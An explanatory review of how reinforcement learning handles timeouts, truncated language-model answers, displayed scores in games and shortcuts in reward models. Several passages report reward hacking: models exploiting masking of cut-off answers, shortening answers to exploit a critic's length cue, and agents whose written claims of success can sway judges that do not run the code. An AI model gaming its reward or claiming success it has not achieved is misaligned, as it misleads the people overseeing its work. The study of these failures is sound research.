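By contrast, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that handling timeouts correctly had no apparent effect on reward in their large PPO-style study, which also used a limit of 1,000 steps. This may be because their agents learned from fresh experience, so outdated timeouts could not accumulate in a buffer, but the studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish this. Pardo and colleagues did find a large benefit with PPO, but on shorter training episodes, where each timeout discards a larger share of the future reward. Overall, the evidence supports handling timeouts correctly as a safe default, though the gain ranges from nothing to the difference between success and failure.

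### From "done" to "terminated" and "truncated"

For years, widely used software made the mistake easy. Before version 0.26, OpenAI Gym reported the end of an episode with a single flag called "done", which meant only that the environment needed resetting. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was responsible, but many programmers didn't know about it. They computed the target as

r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)

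This removes the future value at every ending, including a timeout. The error was common even in teaching material, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. In July 2022, Gymnasium's developers checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm for learning action values. Only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents handled timeouts correctly. That library had its own interface, which returned a discount factor instead of a "done" flag.

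Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and the correct target became

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

Gym's developers considered a less disruptive change, in which "done" would include the extra information but still behave like an ordinary true-or-false value. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running without an error and without using the distinction. They also decided not to return a discount factor, partly because Gym was supposed to describe environments without assuming anything about the learning method.

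Even with the new flags, the designer must decide whether a time limit is part of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classifies a deadline that is part of the task as a termination, and adds that the agent's observation must then include the remaining time. But the library's standard tool for imposing a limit always reports a truncation, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*. A designer who uses this tool for a deadline that is part of the task, and then follows the recommended update, will get a value function that doesn't account for the deadline.

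### Cut-off answers in language-model training

Researchers face the same choice when they train language models by reinforcement learning. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. A length limit cuts off long answers, often before they contain any result. Researchers can count these cut-off answers as failures, mask them so that they don't directly change the model, or bootstrap by estimating how they would have ended.

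How cut-offs are handled changes what the value means. Without discounting, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that it will earn the reward. If cut-offs count as failures, this is the probability of reaching a correct result within the limit. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, it is the probability of reaching a correct result if the model could continue past the limit.

Many of these methods have no critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward replaces a value estimate. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, usually divided by the standard deviation. If a group of eight contains three correct answers, one wrong answer and four that hit the limit, the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are as follows.

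| Treatment of cut-off answers | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Mask, but keep in the average | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Mask and exclude from the average | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

Either kind of masking removes the penalty for reaching the limit but keeps the penalty for finishing with a wrong answer. This second penalty is largest when the average excludes the cut-off answers, so excluding them gives the model the strongest incentive to keep writing when it is likely to be wrong.

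The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares these three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter mathematical reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the average excluded cut-off answers, the finished answers became more accurate, but a growing share of answers hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. The researchers describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the training objective instead of improving. Masking the cut-off answers but still counting them in the average gave intermediate results.

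Counting cut-offs as failures has a side effect of its own. The report writes the expected reward for a prompt as a product:

probability of finishing × accuracy among finished answers

A model can increase this product just by writing less. In the Skywork training run, the limit initially cut off about 40% of answers. Over the first 100 training steps, reward rose mainly because more answers finished, while accuracy among the finished answers fell sharply before it began to recover.

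This pressure did no lasting harm. When the researchers raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens for testing, all three treatments gave the same accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Counting cut-off answers as failures during training had also shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. Length and accuracy increased again in later stages with higher limits. The team therefore used no mask in its final method.

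*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with penalties at four successive stages of training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the better choice depends on the limit. At 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of answers, masking helped notably. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and close to zero at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained with penalties did better, scoring 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a recent set of programming problems. The AIME gap is weak evidence by itself, because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the model trained with penalties scored higher on all four tests in the comparison. Its advantage persisted when the models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

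*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found that masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000, and it offers an explanation. The lower limit interrupts many answers that are still making progress, so penalising them punishes sound reasoning. At the higher limit, a larger share of cut-off answers consists of repetition that would never have ended. The two groups need different treatment even though the limit cut off both. This doesn't explain why the Skywork researchers saw no gain at 8,000 tokens, and the three projects differ in their starting models and other training details.

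A compromise reduces the reward gradually as an answer approaches the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one version, in which the penalty is zero up to a safe length L_safe and then grows in a straight line to λ at the maximum L_max:

penalty = λ × max(0, (length − L_safe) / (L_max − L_safe))

A length penalty makes length affect reward directly, so a value function that uses length is no longer relying on a spurious cue. If a later stage of training removed the penalty, the same value function would underestimate the value of long answers.

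### Agents that run out of turns

Language models that act as agents, for example by editing software or searching the web, can run out of turns or time as well as tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on a software-repair agent, describes how counting every such run as a failure can harm training. Early in training, about 20% of runs ended at a limit and received no reward. The average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. The researchers tested the code left by the runs that hit a limit and found that about 24.3% of these runs had fixed the problem. Roughly one in twenty of all runs had therefore succeeded but counted as a failure, often because the agent kept checking its work instead of submitting it.

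The researchers responded by submitting whatever code existed when a run reached a limit. A correct forced submission earned 0.5, half the normal reward. They also made the agent time-aware by displaying the number of remaining steps after every turn. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems solved on a standard test from 57.8% to 61.4% for the larger of two models. The researchers made several other changes too, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of showing the remaining steps.

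Other projects make different choices. rLLM's *deep swe*, the documentation for another programming agent, describes masking runs that exceed the length limit or time out. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) masks research-agent runs that end at a limit but keeps them in the group average. *Long-MDR* (2026) penalises a research agent for reaching a limit only when its answer is unsuccessful. Because these systems treat the same unfinished run differently, their estimates of success are not directly comparable.

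### Estimating how an unfinished answer would have ended

Bootstrapping avoids having to choose between a penalty and no signal. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, applies it to a model that can write up to 24,000 tokens but pauses for an update every 8,000. The method assumes that one more token would leave the value unchanged. With no discounting and no reward before the end, the one-step advantage estimate at the pause is therefore zero. Earlier tokens still receive credit or blame through changes in the critic's estimates along the answer.

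Unfinished answers continue in the next round, and the critic learns only from the true outcomes of completed answers, so an error at the pause doesn't become a training target for the critic. The model scored 62% on AIME 2024, and the method took 60% less training time than ordinary PPO at a similar score.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, go further and base the reward on a critic's value. They first trained a critic alongside a mathematical reasoning model, using about 560,000 answers that a program had checked. They then froze the critic and kept training the model without checking any more answers. Each answer, complete or not, received a reward of 1 if the critic's value at its last token, corrected for length, exceeded a threshold.

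With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the answers in each batch were unfinished. The model still averaged 47.6% on two mathematics tests during training, against 46.6% for a PPO model that received checked rewards under the same limit. It used 264 hours of processor time, compared with 327 for the PPO model. Each method was run only once, so the one-point lead is weak evidence of an improvement, but the result shows that value estimates can replace many missing outcomes.

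The method fails when the cut comes too early. Li and colleagues tested how well the critic could judge partial answers by calculating how often it ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem, where chance would give 50%. It did so 84% of the time after 4,096 tokens but only 60% after 1,024. When they trained a model with a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers finished. The model's success rate in training rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while its score on separate problems with a much longer limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

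The critic also relied on length. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to receive lower values (correlation −0.43). When the researchers used the uncorrected value as the reward, the model exploited this by shortening its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Length is a cue to elapsed time here because it counts the tokens written so far. The critic may have learned this cue in training, where limits of 8,192 and then 5,120 tokens made long answers more likely to fail.

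## Do game-playing agents rely on the displayed score and timer?

Many video games show a running score on every frame, and some also show a timer. These displays are a cue much like answer length. Experiments show that they can change how well agents play. There is less evidence about whether they affect value estimates, and most of it comes from saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect a network's output.

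### Saliency maps of value estimates

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) raised this question in *Graying the black box*, while studying DQN agents that played games on the Atari 2600, an early home console. DQN has no separate actor. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, so an error in these estimates can directly change its behaviour.

The researchers made a saliency map by calculating how much DQN's value estimate would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then drawing the result over the frame. In several games, the map highlighted the digits of the score. The researchers concluded that DQN was using these pixels in its estimates.

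This evidence shows that the value estimate responds to the score pixels. But the calculation covers only tiny changes in brightness, while a real change in the score replaces whole digits. The map doesn't show whether such a change would raise or lower the estimate, or by how much.

The same study found that the estimates also tracked the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. DQN's estimate rose as the agent dug a tunnel through one side of the wall and peaked when the tunnel opened and the ball could get above the bricks. A bug sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the estimates were high then too. This pattern would be hard to explain if the network used only the score.

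DQN trains on rewards limited to between −1 and 1, so a brick worth several points counts the same as a brick worth one, and the rewards don't add up to the game's score. Zahavy and colleagues saw the effect in Pac-Man, where a bonus box is worth 100 points but counted as 1 in training. Frames with a visible box received lower value estimates. Interpreting a DQN value estimate as a number of points will therefore often be wrong, whether or not the network relies on the display.

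### Breakout's second screen

Breakout seemed to show why relying on the score might matter. When the player clears the wall, a second, identical wall appears, and only the score distinguishes the new screen from the first. In training, high scores had usually appeared with a nearly empty screen, so a network that used the score to judge how many bricks remained could undervalue the full second wall. Zahavy and colleagues gave the maximum score as 896, or 448 per screen, and noted that the best agents of the time stalled at around 450.

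Those maximums appear to be for the original arcade machine. The Atari 2600 version has six rows of 18 bricks, worth 432 points in total, so clearing two screens gives 864. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also gives 864 as the best possible score. An average of 450 is still close to the score for clearing one screen.

The score is partly a valid cue here, because only two walls of bricks ever appear. Clearing the first wall brings up the second, but clearing the second brings no more bricks, and the score shows which wall the agent is on. Suppose that an agent breaks one brick every ten steps, that each brick gives a reward of 1, and that γ = 0.99. The value at the start of either wall is then about 9.6, because the second wall is more than 1,000 steps away from the start of the first and discounting reduces its contribution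 to almost nothing. At the step that breaks the last brick, the correct value is about 10.5 on the first wall and 1 on the second. An accurate value function would therefore depend on the score only near the end of each wall.

The stall may have another cause. Zahavy and colleagues found that when few bricks remained, the ball often settled into a fixed path that missed them all, and their agent kept returning to the same situations. An agent stuck like this may never reach the second wall, so its low score would not be evidence that it had misjudged that wall.

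Later agents have cleared both screens, which gives a score of 864. The 2021 study compared A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, with three versions of it with an added attention mechanism, and all four reached that score at least once in 100 games. If these agents received the whole screen, as Atari agents usually do, the unfamiliar scores did not always stop them from playing the second wall well.

A typical game still seems to end before the second wall appears. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of agent on Breakout. The average of the middle half of each agent's results ranged from 41 to 391 points, less than a full wall is worth. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, used the same kind of average, and none of their agents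 exceeded 380. These averages therefore reveal little about play on the second wall. All of these figures measure behaviour, so they don't show what happened to the value estimates when the second wall appeared.

### Training without the display

Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels, but left this for later work. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) ran a similar test in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They mainly studied reward models, which can also pick up on the score, but they trained agents on the games' true rewards as well, with the score either visible or removed. The agents that could see the score did better in both Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game.

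Song and colleagues found the opposite effect in Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent runs and jumps through a level from left to right. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds, which move backwards across the screen as Sonic advances.

The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, not Sonic or the level, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. The game is deterministic, so the same button presses at the same moments always have the same result, and an agent can use the timer to decide when to press each button. But if every level starts with the same readings, the agent can't at first identify the level from the scoreboard. Part of its success may therefore come from a general rhythm of running and jumping that works in many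 levels. The result shows that the scoreboard is enough to do well in training, but an agent that sees the whole picture might still use something else.

In a further experiment, researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle while training such agents. Reward on the unseen levels rose with both image-processing networks they tried, the small NatureCNN and the larger IMPALA. The table compares these results with those of Michaud and colleagues.

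| Game and network | Tested on | Reward with display | Reward without display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic, NatureCNN | Unseen levels | 1,052 | 1,141 | +8% |
| Sonic, IMPALA | Unseen levels | 1,130 | 1,250 | +11% |
| Breakout | Same game as in training | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Seaquest | Same game as in training | 1,746 | 934 | −47% |

The standard deviation between Sonic training runs was 40, so the two gains are about two and three times the usual variation from run to run. They are still small compared with the gap between training and test. Agents that had reached 5,000 in training scored only 1,141 and 1,250 on the new levels, even without the scoreboard. The training and test scores are not fully comparable, because the test runs began from various positions within the levels. But most of the difficulty with new levels evidently had causes other than the scoreboard, and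 the clouds and textures were still visible.

The Atari and Sonic results are compatible, because a score that tracks progress can help an agent in the game it trained on but mislead it in levels where the same score appears in a different situation. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two projects used different games and training methods. Atari results also vary a good deal between training runs, so the size of the losses in Breakout and Seaquest is uncertain.

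The loss in Seaquest probably occurred because the score had helped the agents recognise how far a game had progressed, or had made learning easier in some other way. A legitimate use of the score, predicting when the game will award an extra submarine, can't explain the loss. The game awards one every 10,000 points, but the agents averaged less than 2,000, so they would rarely, if ever, have earned one.

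Both projects measured the reward agents collected. Neither result shows whether removing the display made the value estimates more accurate, because covering the scoreboard during training affects both the actor and the critic.

### A survey of claims based on saliency maps

Removing the display during training produces a different agent. To find out what an existing agent relies on, researchers need to change the display while it plays. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* after finding that researchers rarely tested conclusions drawn from saliency maps.

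A survey of 90 papers found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used saliency maps as evidence, all from 11 of the papers. In 40 cases, the researchers explained the agent's behaviour as well as noting where the map was bright. Only three claims had further experimental support. For one of these, researchers who suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route placed an extra pellet beside the usual path, and the agent went past without collecting it.

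The 43 claims without further evidence included Zahavy and colleagues' claim about the score and one by Mott and colleagues, who had seen an agent's attention fall on the score in Seaquest and described the score as important for calculating value. Both claims are plausible, but neither team had changed the score to see whether the value estimate changed too.

Atrey and colleagues also showed that a natural reading of a saliency map can be wrong. Breakout agents are well known for digging tunnels, and a map that is bright around a tunnel seems to show that the agent is aiming at it. But the brightness around the tunnel changed when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, tunnel included, and again when they moved the ball and paddle. Because the map depended on where the tunnel was, it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general.

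### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must cover every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, another actor-critic algorithm, and noticed that the score was often as bright on its saliency maps as the player's character. They considered two explanations: the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or, because the game is deterministic, it might have learned a kind of lookup table that links each score to the next move.

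The researchers changed the score in four ways, using a reimplementation of the game that let them alter its internal state. For each change, they averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of a game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to normal play, for two kinds of saliency map. An object map is made by comparing the network's output with and without a whole object, and a perturbation map is made by blurring one small region at a time.

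| Change to the score | Correlation, object map | Correlation, perturbation map |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Start at 3,000 and fall by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died early. The brightness of the score on the saliency maps stayed close to its normal pattern throughout. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results.

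The researchers describe the correlations for object maps as insignificant in all but one case, but in their table three of the four have p-values below 0.001. Only the fixed score's correlation, with a p-value of 0.20, is insignificant. The significant correlations still don't make saliency a good measure of reliance, because the strongest correlation in the table accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The researchers also set saliency to zero once an agent had died, which could produce some correlation by itself.

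The experiment is the strongest evidence here that an agent's behaviour depends on the displayed score. The researchers changed the score in a trained agent's game while the passages and enemies followed their usual rules, and the agent played worse. The reason is less clear, because a score that jumps at random is unlike anything in training, and a sudden change in any other part of the screen might also have disrupted the agent. Altering some unimportant part of the picture just as often would be a useful control.

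Of the four changes to the score, Atrey and colleagues single out the two erratic ones, the resets and the random numbers, as degrading performance. If the agent used the score to look up its next move, a fixed score should do about as much harm as a random one, because neither indicates how far the agent has got. Some of the harm may therefore come from the sudden changes themselves.

The steady saliency also doesn't show that the score had little effect on the network. In the corridor game, the value function "10 minus score" falls by 1 for every point, so its sensitivity to the score is constant. A saliency map would look the same after someone replaced a score of 4 with a score of 9, even though the value estimate would fall from 6 to 1. A network that relies on the score in this simple way should produce steady saliency, but so could a network that hardly uses the score.

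The A2C agent had a critic, but the published results for the four changes cover only reward and saliency, so they don't show whether the critic's value estimates changed with the false score. The lookup-table explanation could hold even if those estimates were accurate, because the actor could depend on the score while the critic used the rest of the screen.

### Object masks and simplified games

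More recent work has developed better tools for testing agents, but none of its reported experiments isolates the score or timer. One of these tools, OCAtari, extracts a list of objects from an Atari game, either from the picture or from the console's memory, and can filter out score displays. Delfosse and colleagues used it to train PPO agents on eight games, giving them only the horizontal and vertical positions of moving objects in the last two frames. These agents did at least as well as agents trained on the full picture.

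A score display stays in roughly the same place when its number changes, so its position reveals almost nothing about the score. The result therefore suggests that agents don't need the score to play those eight games well. It doesn't show that agents trained on the full picture ignore the score.

Removing misleading cues by filtering out everything that looks like a display would also discard useful information in some games. In Seaquest, a gauge at the bottom of the screen shows how long the submarine can stay under water before its oxygen runs out and it is lost. In the 2021 attention study, only the agent with attention on both its policy and its value output learned to surface for oxygen, and it scored higher than the others. Its attention maps emphasised the gauge.

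Blüml and colleagues used a broader method called OCCAM, which blacks out everything except the detected objects before the picture reaches the network. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and another replaces each object with a plain white box. They trained PPO agents with these masks on 12 games and tested them on altered versions of those games.

The masks helped a lot when only colours changed. In a boxing game, recolouring the two fighters reduced the average score of an agent trained on the full picture from 96 to −2, while the agent that received plain boxes dropped only from 99 to 96. Changes to the rules were harder to handle. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars at the edge of the screen. This left the road clear, but the average score of the agent with plain boxes still fell from 33 to 0.

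These results show that removing visual detail can make behaviour more robust, but not whether removing the displayed score contributes, because the masks remove the background, textures and colours together. They may also remove the score, depending on whether the detector counts it as an object. Blüml and colleagues measured the agents' game scores and did not test the accuracy of their value estimates.

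The 2025 study of simplified games has a similar limit. It introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on 32 of these versions across 17 games, and compared the agents with 128 people on 15 of the versions. In Kangaroo, removing all the dangers raised the average human score from about 460 to 2,431, but a PPO agent that had averaged 13,525 in the original game scored 0 in the altered one.

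Their Pong example also shows that when a saliency map highlights several objects, it doesn't reveal which of them the agent depends on. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's. Maps for a PPO agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. But when the researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the agent's average result fell from 18 points ahead to 15 behind, because it had relied on the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was.

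None of the 32 tested versions changes only the displayed score or timer, but an altered version of Asterix changes the score indirectly. In Asterix, the player collects some objects while avoiding others, and the altered version replaces the main character with Obelix. A random player's average score rises from 219 to 2,063, so the objects are evidently worth about nine times as much, and the displayed score soon climbs well beyond its usual range. An IMPALA agent (IMPALA here names both a training algorithm and a network) averaged 3,543 in the original game and 240,218 in the altered one, so unfamiliar scores clearly did not stop it from playing well. DQN's average fell from 10,212 to 3,812 even though the objects were worth more, but the new character and objects may have caused that drop.

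HackAtari also includes some relevant options that the researchers did not test. Kangaroo, Donkey Kong and Kung-Fu Master have versions with unlimited time, and Frostbite has one that changes the colour of the on-screen display. Unlimited time changes the rules, so the correct value may change along with the timer display. The colour change affects neither the rules nor the numbers shown.

A direct test would change only the displayed digits and record the critic's output for frames that are otherwise identical. OCAtari lets researchers read and write the console's memory, which would make this fairly easy in many games. In games such as Seaquest, where the score earns extra lives, editing the image would be safer because changing the score in memory could also change the true return.

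## Why does a learned reward model watch the scoreboard?

Michaud and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models, which are networks trained to predict the reward of a step or the quality of a trajectory. They removed the score from the screen and recorded how a trained network's predictions changed. Designers use such a model when they can't write a formula for the reward, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. If those predictions depend on the wrong feature, the agent may learn the wrong behaviour.

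### Changes and levels

A value function and a reward model can both depend on the score, but they use different information from it. In the corridor game, the value function "10 minus score" treats the level of the score as a sign of progress. A reward model has an easier task, because the score goes up exactly when the agent earns a point. It can output 1 if the digits have just changed and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't need to tell a 4 from a 9.

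The value estimate and the reward model therefore fail under different interventions. Suppose the fifth step adds 4 to the displayed score instead of 1, and the score then rises normally. The value estimate is 3 too low for the rest of the episode, but the reward model is still right at every step. If the display instead freezes at 4, the value estimate stays at 6 until the end, when no reward is left. The reward model outputs 0 at every remaining step, although each still earns a point.

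More varied training levels would not weaken the reward model's shortcut, because a new point changes the score's digits in every level. Using levels that award different totals only breaks the link between the score and the remaining reward.

### Breakout and Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models by regression on the game's true reward, which was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise. Each network received the four latest frames from games played by an expert agent, so a recent change in the displayed score could be visible. Human judgements are noisier than true rewards, so this method should produce unusually accurate reward models.

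The researchers then made saliency maps of the predicted reward by blurring one small region at a time. In Breakout, the ball's position usually mattered most. This makes sense because a ball far from the bricks can't earn a point, while a ball about to hit one soon will. In Seaquest, the score display affected the prediction most consistently.

Breakout and Seaquest both display a score, and Michaud and colleagues attribute the network's use of different cues in the two games to when that score updates. If a brick breaks at step 20 in Breakout, the reward arrives at step 20 but the digits change at step 21, so the frames the network uses to predict the reward still show the old score. Seaquest updates its display at once, so the network can detect a reward from the change in the digits.

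Removing the score from the frames supported this explanation. The Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier, while the Breakout model still gave 0 or 1 at the right moments. The Breakout result is a partial control because it shows that removing the score does not disrupt every reward model.

### A rule that works for the wrong reason

A simpler experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows that a reward model can also learn a shortcut when no score is displayed. An agent moves through a small grid to a goal block in one of two corners and gets a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The reward model receives one picture from before each move and one from after it. Under the game's own rule, the reward depends on where the block is in the first picture and whether the agent covers that spot in the second.

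A saliency map showed that the model's output depended almost entirely on the second picture. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. In training, the two rules agree because the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

They tested this guess with pictures that never occur in the game. When they deleted the block, the model gave a value close to 1, as if the agent had reached the goal. With two blocks and the agent covering one, it gave a value close to 0. Adding many more blocks produced a large negative number.

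The researchers then trained agents in a version of the grid with a goal in both corners. The model's outputs there were badly wrong, with about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. Agents trained on these outputs still earned almost the same return as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal was still better than anything else the agent could do.

The same model could still fail badly elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid containing an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The model would reward the agent for going to that object, but the true return would be zero.

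### When wrong predictions still train a useful agent

Michaud and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train PPO agents on the two Atari games for 10 million steps. They had trained all the reward models with the score visible. The table compares the true reward these agents earned with the earlier results for agents trained on the true reward.

| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
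|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

An agent trained with the noisy Seaquest model still played better than chance. Removing the score reduced the return of agents trained on learned rewards by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, even though only the Seaquest model relied on the score. Noisy predictions therefore can't be the main explanation for both losses. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, so the agents' own use of it probably caused some of the loss. The table gives one figure per condition and no measure of variation between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

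Michaud and colleagues caution that a large change in a reward model's output need not ruin the policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes all the predictions but leaves the best policy as it was. So does replacing each reward R with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state. On the other hand, a small change that swaps the rewards of the best and second-best states can change what the agent should do. Saliency maps treat all changes in output alike, so they can reveal that a model depends on the score but not whether this will harm the agent.

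### Hiding the score

Researchers who train reward models on Atari games had already been hiding the score as a precaution. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents from comparisons between pairs of short clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards that the model predicts over the two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

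exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match people's choices. The researchers told people to judge only what happened in a clip, and to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. The total score was therefore a poor guide to the right answer, but a change in the score during the clip was a very good one.

The one-step delay in Breakout's displayed score would not have prevented this shortcut. Each Atari clip lasted 25 steps, so a point scored in any of the first 24 would change the digits before the clip ended. The model could assign the reward one step late and still get the clip's total almost right.

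Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added recorded human play to this method and hid the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). Brown, Goo and colleagues trained reward models on 12 games ranked from worst to best, and hid considerably more than the score (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019).

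| Project | Hidden in every game | Also hidden in some games | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Score | Enemy ship count (Beam Rider), speedometer (Enduro) | The score could make the reward trivial to infer |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Score | – | To prevent inferring the reward from the score |
| Brown and colleagues | Score and lives | Sector and ship count (Beam Rider), race position (Enduro), divers and oxygen (Seaquest), power and inventory (Hero) | The network might look only at the score, for example by counting its digits |

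The first two projects also hid the ends of episodes from the agent. Christiano and colleagues point out that ending an episode when the agent dies or falls over reveals something about the task, even if the agent never receives the true reward. They turned each game into one continuous episode, and when a program supplied the comparisons, it penalized the hidden endings in every game except Pong.

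Brown and colleagues were concerned that a reward model could count the digits in the score, a shortcut that uses the score's level rather than a change in it. Their training method makes the level informative. For most games, they paired a clip from a worse playthrough with an equally long clip from a better one, and the better playthrough's clip never started earlier. They found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, probably in part because it encouraged the predicted reward to rise as a playthrough progressed. With these pairs, a reward model that only measured elapsed time would rank every pair correctly unless both clips started at the same step. A reward model trained this way can therefore use a score or clock much as a value function does, and models that score robot videos for progress have a similar problem.

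Hiding the displays left other signs of progress visible. The saliency maps of Brown and colleagues' Breakout model were brightest on the remaining bricks, and its predicted reward was highest when many bricks were gone. In Enduro, a racing game, the maps also highlighted the odometer, a distance counter that the researchers had not covered. In Pong, the model gave higher rewards to long playthroughs that neither side clearly won. Still, agents trained on the learned rewards outscored the best of the 12 ranked playthroughs in seven of eight games. In Breakout they averaged 221 points, while the best ranked playthrough scored 32.

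Hiding the score also doesn't prevent agents from exploiting a reward model's other errors. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful training runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that greatly raised the predicted reward while lowering the true score. Updating the reward model during training largely prevented this, because annotators could mark the exploits as bad as they appeared.

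Masking the score is still optional in some research software. seals (*Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*), a toolkit for testing reward-learning methods, removes hidden sources of reward information from its simulated-robot tasks, but most of its Atari games still show the score. Researchers can use a separate seals tool to cover rectangles of the screen they choose.

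### Reward models that trust a report of success

In Seaquest, the agent can't change the score without scoring, so a reward model that detects changes in the digits is hard to exploit as long as the display works. Reward models for coding and computer-use agents are more exposed because they often receive a record that the agent partly wrote. The agent can write "the fix works" in that record whether or not it has succeeded.

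In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge, without running the code, whether an attempted software repair was correct. They used it to choose the best of 26 attempts at each problem. When the judge received both the code change and the record of the agent's work, the chosen attempt was correct for 42.8% of problems. With a judge trained on the code change alone, the figure was 37.6%, although the change itself determines whether the repair works.

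The record may also contain legitimate evidence, such as the output of tests the agent ran, so this gap doesn't measure how far the judge relied on the agent's claims. Jain and colleagues examined an incorrect repair that the judge had accepted. The network gave the most attention to two passages in which the agent said it had fixed the issue and handled the edge cases. This is one example based on attention, so it has the same weakness as a saliency map. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) similarly warns that judges that don't run the code can be sensitive to surface features such as style.

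Broader evidence comes from agents that operate computers by clicking and typing. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Each judge normally received the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers then varied this input.

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
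|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input judged again, with random sampling | Little | 6–9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text, so a confident claim of success can fool a judge. The table supports the first point better than the second. Most of the lost accuracy came from removing the actions. These can be sound evidence, since text typed on an earlier page may not appear in the last few screenshots. The judges also always had at least one screenshot, so the small effect of changing the selection of screenshots doesn't show that they ignored the screen. A more direct test would change only the closing message of a failed run.

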